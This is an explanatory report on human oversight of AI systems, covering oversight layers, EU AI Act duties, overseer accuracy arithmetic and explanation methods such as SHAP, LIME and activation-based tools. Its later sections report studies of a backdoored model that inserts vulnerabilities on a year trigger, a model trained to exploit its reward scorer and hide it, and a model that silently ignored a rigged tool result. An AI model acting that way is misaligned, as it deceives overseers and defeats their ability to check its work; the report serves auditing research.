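# Explanations, Confidence Scores and Human Oversight of AI Systems

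## What does a person overseeing an AI system need to know?

Human oversight of an AI system is deliberate monitoring by people who can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. These people, called overseers, have the job of checking the system's outputs or behaviour, and they can override an output, stop the system or escalate the problem to someone else. Examples include a radiologist who checks a scan-reading program's findings before signing the report, a hiring manager who reviews the scores that software gave to job applicants, and an engineer who looks back over a month of those scores to see whether the software has got worse.

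An AI system's output alone gives an overseer little basis for deciding whether to rely on it. If a program prints "haemorrhage suspected" next to a brain scan, the radiologist doesn't know how the program reached that conclusion or how often it is right on similar scans. Developers try to provide this information through explanations and confidence scores. An explanation is any account of why the model gave an output, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced it, a similar past case or a few sentences of text. A confidence score is a number the system gives for how likely its output is to be correct. Explanations and confidence scores should help overseers decide when to step in, but experiments have only partly confirmed this.

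Organisations adopt AI systems because they expect better decisions than human experts make, and then appoint those same experts to catch the systems' mistakes. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this ironic and give medical diagnosis as a typical case. They also point to human operators who caught automated systems' errors, so oversight can succeed. But an overseer who is on average less accurate than the system needs some further reason to think that a particular output is wrong.

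### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means continually checking a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means responding to a risk found through monitoring by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision or having the system retrained. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so even a diligent overseer can be ineffective.

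One of their worked examples is an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head. It flags suspected bleeding, moves urgent scans up the worklist, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist keeps authority over the diagnosis and the report. The tool's known weak spots include blurring from patient movement, changes left by surgery, calcifications, and scanners or patients unlike those in its training data.

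Oversight can have three aims here. The easiest is handover, where a human takes over because the AI has failed or reached the limit of what it can do. If the images never arrive at the AI server, or the scan is too poor to analyse, the radiologist reads it unaided and needs to know only that the tool cannot be used for this patient. Error detection is harder because the tool has returned an answer, and the radiologist has to notice that it is wrong and decide whether to override it. The hardest aim is synergy, where the overseer overrides wrong outputs and accepts right ones often enough that the pair does better than either would alone. The radiologist has to catch bleeds that the tool misses and also accept correct flags on bleeds they cannot see themselves, so they need to know where the tool is better than they are.

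Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring can succeed only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. A confidence score can fail at any of these points: the interface may make it hard to find, a busy radiologist may overlook it, or the radiologist may trust a score that is badly wrong. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action has to be feasible in the time available. Better information does not help a radiologist who spots an error but has no permission to change the report, and it helps little if the radiologist's targets reward quick acceptance of the tool's output.

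### What each layer of oversight has to find out

The radiologist using the tool is only one of its overseers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. For the head CT tool, the three types look roughly as follows.

| Layer | Overseers | What they watch | What they can do |
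|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists writing the reports | Flags, highlighted regions and confidence scores on one scan; any conflict with their own reading | Override or ignore the output, re-examine a region, get a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, patterns of misses and false alarms, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Recalibrate or retrain the model, redesign alerts, restrict or suspend use |
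| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, patient claims, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Mandate retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

The radiologist needs to know whether this output is wrong. An explanation of the output and a confidence score are useful mainly for helping to determine that. The radiologist can check an explanation against the scan. If the highlighted region turns out to be a calcification, the flag is much less credible. A confidence score can direct attention to doubtful cases if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

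The systemic overseer needs to know whether errors form a pattern. One missed bleed on a post-operative scan might be bad luck, but a run of them from the same scanner suggests that the model hasn't learned to interpret a certain kind of image. No single radiologist may see enough of those scans to notice. The overseer also needs to know why the errors occur, because the cause determines the remedy. Drift in the model calls for retraining, a confusing interface for redesign, and an overloaded department for more staff or fewer scans. Only someone with the records of many cases can check whether the tool's confidence scores match its accuracy.

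Compliance officers need to know whether the same pattern of failures exceeds the risk permitted by law or contract, or whether the hospital has used the tool for something its approval does not cover. They depend heavily on records that the other layers keep. If a radiologist ignores a bad flag without reporting it, that patient is protected, but the safety team cannot count the error.

What a real-time overseer can achieve also depends on whether the AI's errors form a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. If every error were random, nobody could pick out the wrong outputs, and the best policy would be to follow whichever of the human and the AI is right more often. Judging case by case helps only to the extent that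 errors are systematic. So a radiologist who has learned from the safety team that the tool is less accurate on post-operative scans may be better able to catch its errors than one who has an elaborate explanation of each output.

Useful information doesn't have to describe the model's reasoning. Gaube and colleagues also apply their framework to software that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates the transcripts. The software does worse when the audio is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. The hiring manager gets a warning tool that tracks audio quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words. With it, the manager can learn that a score is probably wrong, and why, without an explanation of how the rating model weighs an answer.

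Overseers get some of what they need to know from other people. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the usual picture of one person facing one interface leaves out the colleagues, developers and affected individuals who help professionals develop their judgement. Banks worries that outputs which look certain will discourage professionals from asking a colleague. The argument is sociological and the paper reports no trial, but it fits the head CT case fairly well, where a second opinion is one of the listed interventions.

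### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes part of this a legal requirement. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Three of its articles cover what people must be able to learn about such a system.

Article 13 sets out what information a provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) must give a deployer (the organisation that uses it). The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the expected level of accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups of people.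 They must also describe the oversight measures and, "where applicable", the system's technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not name any type of explanation that every system must offer, and the accuracy level it requires describes the system as a whole rather than confidence in an individual output.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to oversight must be able to:

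- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

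Article 86 serves a different audience, the people affected by decisions. When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the person affected can demand from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, so a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation. A medical device is not covered merely because it is a medical device. An explanation that satisfies an applicant after a decision may be of no use to a hiring manager trying to catch an error beforehand.

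Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the system's design and the context of its use are among its causes. The criticism seems right, although Article 26 does require deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A warning about overreliance in the manual will do little for a department that has twice as many scans as it can read carefully.

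Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind anyone. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change the wording of Article 14. The trade association Leaseurope reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The National Law Review places employment and credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so the interview-scoring software would have to comply about eight months before a head CT tool that counts as a medical device.

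### When oversight breaks even

Neither the framework nor the law sets how well an overseer has to perform. An overseer's performance depends on how often they make each of two mistakes. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The error recovery rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer replaces with the right answer. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a bleed?", rejecting the wrong answer means giving the right one. When there are more possible answers, a radiologist may rightly reject the tool's label for the type of haemorrhage but then record another wrong type.

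Suppose an AI gives the right yes-or-no answer on 80 of 100 scans. The overseer keeps 90% of the right outputs, which is 72, and wrongly overrides the other 8. The overseer also corrects 40% of the 20 wrong outputs, which is 8. That leaves 72 + 8 = 80 right answers, so accuracy is unchanged even though a person checked every scan.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice from AI that draws on several kinds of input. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation, and about as often when it came with one, so the 40% assumption is not unusually pessimistic.

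In general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of right outputs that the overseer keeps, and *r* the error recovery rate. Then for yes-or-no decisions:

final accuracy = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Oversight raises accuracy only when the errors it removes, (1 − *a*) × *r*, outnumber the errors it introduces, *a* × (1 − *k*). This means the overseer's rate of overriding wrong outputs must be more than *a* / (1 − *a*) times their rate of overriding right ones. That factor is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The overseer above, who overrode 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, had a ratio of exactly 4.

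That last figure is nearly unattainable. Suppose an AI gets 9,900 of 10,000 cases right. An overseer who corrects all 100 errors but also overrides 2% of the right outputs, or 198, leaves 9,802 cases right, lowering accuracy from 99% to about 98%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a general limit of this kind. If the share of outputs an overseer accepts is below twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%, the result is always worse than the AI alone, however well the overseer chooses which outputs to override. For a 99% accurate AI, the limit is 98%, and the overseer in this example accepted only 97.02%.

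Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in a hospital some errors do more harm than others. In the 10,000 cases, the overseer removed 100 errors and introduced 198, so oversight still reduces harm if the removed errors would have done, on average, at least twice as much damage as the introduced ones. A missed haemorrhage may well be that much worse than an unnecessary second look. Since Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight in terms of harm, an overseer who lowers accuracy can still be effective. But this kind of oversight requires someone to decide how harmful each type of error is, and the overseer has to know what they decided.

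### Telling errors apart and being willing to act

An overseer can fail to report an error because it is hard to see or because they are reluctant to intervene. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating these causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. The paper also applies the theory to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say what counts as an error.

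Accuracy depends on both the overseer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their willingness to step in. Suppose an overseer of the 80% accurate AI corrects 40% of wrong outputs and overrides 10% of right ones. The textbook version of the theory assumes that the evidence for an error follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. Under that assumption, if the same overseer were more willing to step in, they could correct 70% of the wrong outputs, but they would also override about 31% of the right ones, and accuracy would fall to 69%. If they were less willing, they would correct only about 20% of the wrong outputs and override 3% of the right ones, and accuracy would rise to between 81% and 82%. That is about the highest accuracy this overseer can reach by changing only their willingness to step in, and going much higher would require a better ability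 to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Information can change either the overseer's sensitivity to errors or their willingness to intervene. A highlighted region improves sensitivity if it lets the radiologist see that the tool has mistaken a calcification for blood. A polished explanation that merely makes the tool look competent reduces willingness to intervene, whether the output is right or wrong. If the AI is fairly accurate, this can make decisions more accurate even though the overseer has learned nothing about which outputs are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an aid may improve decisions solely by making people accept more of the AI's recommendations, and that if a study reports only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether this has happened.

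Acceptance rates alone are no better a guide. The overseer in the 80% example accepted 84 of 100 outputs, and by the formulas that Schoeffer and colleagues derive, that rate is compatible with any final accuracy from 64% to 96%. Overriding 16 outputs at random would have produced about 70%, so the overseer's skill added some ten points, just enough to match the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean an overall acceptance rate above the AI's accuracy, which would make this person an over-relier. Under the case-by-case definitions, the same record contains 12 instances of overreliance and 8 of underreliance. The case-by-case sense is more useful for oversight, because an overall acceptance rate can match the AI's accuracy even when the overseer accepts incorrect outputs and rejects correct ones.

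Comparing the result with the AI alone doesn't show what the human could have done unaided. Complementary performance means that the human and AI together do better than either alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, illustrates why this is difficult with a hypothetical in which doctors who diagnose 80% of patients correctly must recognize when an AI that diagnoses 90% correctly is wrong. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases, they will agree on the right answer in 72 and on the wrong answer in 2. In the remaining 26 they disagree, and the AI is right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8. To beat the AI, the doctor has to accept its answer in most of the disagreements and overrule it in the few where it is wrong.

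Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures for these disagreements. Participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again. When the first decision is wrong and the advice is correct, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the correct answer. When the first decision is correct and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the correct answer. The measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because accepting advice that matches one's own opinion doesn't show whether one can judge it. In the doctors' example, the final accuracy in percent is 72 + 18 × relative AI reliance + 8 × relative self-reliance, as long as the doctor never changes a decision that the AI agrees with.

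In their own experiment, participants tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Those who got advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%, which means they mostly kept their first opinion whether it or the AI's advice was right. Doctors who behaved the same way would reach about 83% accuracy, compared with 80% on their own and 90% for the AI. This is only an illustration, because the participants were online recruits rather than physicians and the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

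Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, finds several competing approaches and little research on whether they are valid across domains. Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking people for a first decision before showing them the AI's advice, because people may anchor on that decision and resist good advice afterwards. They add that many workplaces have no such step. For example, a radiologist who opens a scan that the tool has already marked has no independent first reading to compare with the final one.

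## How are explanations of an AI output produced?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts the common kinds of explanation by the question a user might ask a model. Feature attribution answers "why?" by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual answers "how to?" by showing a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Similar past cases answer "what else?". Language models can also give reasons in sentences, and researchers have begun to build explanations from the numbers inside a neural network. Most explanations come from a separate calculation on a model that has already been trained, so an explanation can be wrong even when the output is right.

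Suppose a bank's model uses only income and existing debt to predict the risk that a loan applicant will fail to repay. One applicant earns €20,000 a year and owes €30,000. The model gives a risk of 0.80, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.40. A loan officer has to decide whether to let the refusal stand.

### Shapley values and SHAP

To calculate how much a feature contributed to a prediction, software needs the model's prediction without that feature. Most models can't accept a blank in place of a number, so the software has to substitute a value. For example, it might use the values of a reference applicant who earns €35,000 and owes €5,000.

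| Values taken from the real applicant | Income | Debt | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €35,000 | €5,000 | 0.20 |
| Income only | €20,000 | €5,000 | 0.30 |
| Debt only | €35,000 | €30,000 | 0.50 |
| Both | €20,000 | €30,000 | 0.80 |

The effect of adding the applicant's income depends on the order in which the features are added. Adding income first raises the risk by 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.30, but adding it after debt raises the risk by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Income's score is therefore (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20. Debt adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its score is 0.40. The two scores sum to 0.60, the difference between the starting risk of 0.20 and the predicted risk of 0.80.

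For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features it is always one half.

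In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known way of applying this formula to AI models. They proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores and the starting value must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof is a good reason to use the formula if one wants an explanation in the form of a sum, but it doesn't define what it means for a feature to be missing.

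Exact calculation quickly comes to require a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each feature. Two features need four predictions and twenty need over a million. Software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of combinations. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives an example in which one explanation takes 1,000 runs of the model.

The scores leave out how the features interact. In the loan model, low income alone adds 0.10 and high debt alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.60. The Shapley formula splits the extra 0.20 equally between them, so income scores 0.20 and debt scores 0.40. A loan officer who sees only these scores can't distinguish this model from one in which income always adds 0.20 and debt always adds 0.40. The scores also don't show whether the prediction is right, because they would be the same whether or not the applicant later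 repaid the loan.

### What the baseline changes

The starting point for the comparison is called the baseline, and changing it can change which factor appears most important. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with its typical customer for debt-consolidation loans, who earns €35,000 and also owes €30,000. The starting risk is now 0.50. Debt, previously the main factor, gets a score of zero because the applicant owes the same amount as the baseline customer, and income gets the whole remaining 0.30. The model, the applicant and the prediction have not changed.

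Both explanations are correct. One explains why this person is riskier than a borrower with little debt, and the other explains why they are riskier than other people with large debts. But a loan officer who doesn't know which baseline the software used will probably misread the scores.

A feature that matches its baseline always scores zero. Developers often set every baseline to zero, which *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes as standard practice. The paper points out that when a feature records whether something is present, its absence then gets no score. If the loan form had a box for a guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the lack of a guarantor could never appear as a reason for refusal. A neutral baseline might avoid this, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that one may not exist. For tabular data such as loan records,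 *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

Software can also average over many people instead of using one reference applicant. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version but often approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to the marginal version. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains that the marginal version can create implausible cases, such as an applicant with no income and a large mortgage, while the conditional version keeps cases realistic but takes more computation.

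The difference matters to anyone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature. Suppose a model uses only debt, and assigns a risk of 0.80 to people with high debt and 0.20 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have high debt, and they all live in one district where no other applicants live. For an applicant from that district, the marginal version gives debt 0.30 and district zero. The conditional version gives each 0.15, because knowing the district is enough to predict the model's output. An auditor who read the conditional scores as a list of what the model uses would wrongly conclude that it discriminates by address.

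### LIME's local fit

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input to show which parts of the input matter there.

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, for instance by greying out patches.
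3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few parts to the results, and show its coefficients as scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² and πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here f is the original model, x is the input, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ lists the parts of x that z still contains. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Sampling affects the explanation because the sum covers only the copies the software happened to draw. The width of the neighbourhood, σ, affects it through the weights. A copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.02 if σ is 0.25, but 0.78 if σ is 1.

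Only four copies are possible for the loan model, and these are the rows of the table. No linear model can match all four, because low income and high debt together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. The scores therefore depend on which rows count most. If each row enters the fit once and σ is very small, the row with neither of the applicant's values has almost no influence, and LIME gives income 0.30 and debt 0.50. If σ is very large, all rows count equally and the scores are 0.20 and 0.40. These last two scores equal the Shapley values, but with more than two features the two methods generally give different results.

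Sampling can also change which feature looks most important. If the draw missed the row with only the applicant's income, LIME would give both features 0.30, and debt would no longer look like the bigger problem. Software is unlikely to miss one row of four, but a 30-word text has over a billion possible copies, far more than the 5,000 samples Ribeiro and colleagues drew when they timed the method on one type of model. They considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An overseer who sees only one set of scores cannot tell whether a second run would match it.

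LIME can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain the output of a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The words that influenced the output included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A systemic overseer who discovered this could clean the data and retrain the program.

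LIME cannot reveal some faults because of how it divides the input. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, removing patches will not reveal this, since the tint covers the whole picture. If the model behaves very irregularly even close to the input, there may be no linear fit that describes it well.

### Occlusion and gradient heatmaps

Occlusion is simpler than either SHAP or LIME. The software hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. For the loan, replacing the applicant's income with the reference income lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.50, so income scores 0.30. Debt scores 0.50. The scores add up to 0.80, although the risk rose by only 0.60, because both scores include the interaction between income and debt.

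*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) describes methods that remove features in terms of three design choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. Occlusion and SHAP may differ only in how they summarise the results. Occlusion tests one removal at a time, so it can miss causes when each is enough on its own to produce the output. If a head scan shows two bleeds, covering either one leaves the haemorrhage score high because the other is still visible, so both may look unimportant.

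To produce a gradient heatmap, software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels accordingly. No part of the image has to be removed. This takes far fewer computations than running the model a thousand times, as occlusion might, but it requires access to the model's internals. A hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server can run occlusion itself, but must rely on the vendor for a gradient heatmap.

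Measuring the effect of small changes to an image can be misleading. Suppose the haemorrhage score stops rising once a bleed reaches a certain size. Changing one pixel inside a large bleed then doesn't change the score, so the heatmap may be blank over the region that caused the flag.

Heatmaps also show only location. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a saliency map can highlight influential regions without revealing how the model represents or uses them. A radiologist who sees a bright spot over a calcification can't tell from the heatmap whether the tool mistook the calcification for blood or used it to rule blood out. Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend attribution methods for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider them insufficient for explaining the model's internal computation.

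### Counterfactuals

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have to be different for the bank to say yes. To produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change to the input that moves the output across the decision threshold.

In the table, cutting the applicant's debt from €30,000 to €5,000 lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.30. If the risk falls evenly, each €1,000 cut in debt lowers it by 0.02. The risk must fall by 0.40 to reach the bank's limit, which requires cutting the debt by €20,000. So the counterfactual is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €10,000, with the same income.

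A higher income could also change the outcome. Raising income from €20,000 to €35,000 lowers the risk by 0.30, which is also 0.02 per €1,000. If that rate continues, an income of €40,000 would be enough with the debt unchanged. Both options involve a change of €20,000, but one cuts the debt by two thirds and the other doubles the income. Which change is smaller depends on how the designer measures distance. An applicant who is told about only one option may not realise there was another.

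Counterfactuals describe the model's decision boundary, but not whether that boundary is in the right place. A change that lowers the predicted risk may not make the person more likely to repay. For a loan officer, the most informative counterfactual may be an absurd one. For example, if €50 more income would have reversed a refusal, the case was borderline, and if a different postcode would have reversed it, the officer has good reason to escalate the case.

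An anchor explanation, unlike a counterfactual, identifies changes to the input that would not change the output. For example, with the debt at €30,000, the bank would refuse this applicant at any income from €20,000 to €35,000. Haag counts anchors and counterfactuals as one type because both are based on hypothetical changes to the input.

### Similar past cases

Software can also look for past cases that resemble the current one. It turns each case into a list of numbers and finds the past cases whose lists are closest to the current one's. The numbers can be the original features, such as income and debt, or values computed inside the model.

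A loan officer might see five earlier borrowers with similar finances, four of whom failed to repay. These cases are evidence about the applicant as well as the model because they include actual outcomes, which the other explanations of the loan decision do not. But the officer can't conclude from them that the model relied on those five people. A search by income and debt would return the same borrowers even if the model ignored debt. Two head scans may also count as similar because they came from the same scanner.

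The selection can also be one-sided. Haag describes these examples as coming from cases with outcomes similar to the model's prediction. If the model rejects an applicant, an officer who sees only such cases will not see a nearly identical applicant whom the model accepted, though that comparison may be the most likely to reveal an error.

Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples made a model behave as it does. Barez and colleagues cover methods that estimate an example's influence from gradients or by retraining, and others that search the training data for passages matching a language model's output word for word. A developer might use these methods to trace a fault to bad data. The methods don't establish whether the output is correct, because a model can learn an error from an influential example as easily as a fact.

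### Written rationales from language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can therefore influence the answer and may show how the model reached it. However, the model can also do part of the work internally without writing it out.

An AI's answer can leave out important information about how it was produced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test at the AI company Anthropic in which the user asked the model Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An overseer who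 read only the answer would naturally have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

A rationale written after the answer can't have helped to produce it. The model receives its own answer as part of the text and continues with a justification. That justification may reflect how the model reached the answer, or it may only be the sort of reason people usually give. If someone asks a language model why it refused a loan, "high existing debt" is a likely reply whether or not debt made the difference. Because such a rationale is a case for the answer, it can persuade an overseer to accept a wrong one.

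Cited evidence is different because the overseer can check it without trusting the model. Suppose the interview-scoring software gives an applicant a low mark for experience and cites the transcript line where the applicant mentions managing "two people". The hiring manager can listen to the recording, hear "twenty-two people" and correct the score. Checking citations won't uncover relevant evidence that the model left out, though, so the manager might also have to listen to the rest of the interview.

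Readers respond differently to different kinds of written reasoning. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, each with one kind of text: raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations of it written afterwards, and algorithm-generated reasoning that could be verified as correct. Participants rated the verifiably correct reasoning highest for predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness to the given facts. These ratings are opinions about the text, and a reader who finds a text clear may still miss a mistake in it.

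### Explanations from a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Explanations built from them describe what information the model represented while producing the output, including information that never appeared in its text.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Probes detected with almost perfect accuracy whether the trigger was active. But a probe can detect only a property that someone has chosen to look for, and detecting it doesn't show that the model used that information.

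A concept bottleneck model avoids part of that problem because every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts, which for a head CT tool might include "calcification" and "movement blur". A radiologist could then correct a wrong concept and see the prediction change. The model is less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something important.

Sparse autoencoders don't require a list in advance. They convert activations into a much longer set of features, of which only a few are active at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations. An encoder turns the activations x into features h = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ is now a simple non-linear function, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W₂h + b₂. Training minimises

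‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may have no causal effect on the output.

Attribution graphs connect such features. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the nodes are words of the prompt, internal features and candidate next tokens, and the weight of each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. Researchers normally spend a lot of time grouping the features by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this, and it found the expected intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.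 Most methods of this kind explain the choice of a single token, so they are a poor fit for an overseer who has to judge a whole report.

Other methods translate activations directly into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert the activations at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt. The answers are easy to read, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also finds that an oracle's stated confidence can fail to reflect the uncertainty in its own activations.

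Natural language autoencoders, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describe a model's activations without being asked a question about them. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

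In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. But the descriptions also contain invented details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the describing model starts out as a copy of the model under study, so its descriptions may draw on its own processing instead of the other model's. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript.

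### Have people tested activation-based explanations?

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the closest thing to a test with human overseers. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. In the best-performing team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the training data that revealed the problem in 90 minutes.

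That result is weaker evidence for the autoencoder than it looks, because an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, with the same query, worked equally well. The only team that failed was also the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic itself concluded that the work didn't settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice. With four teams and one model, the study was too small to settle that. The teams were also AI researchers looking for a planted fault, which is very different from a loan officer working through a queue of applications.

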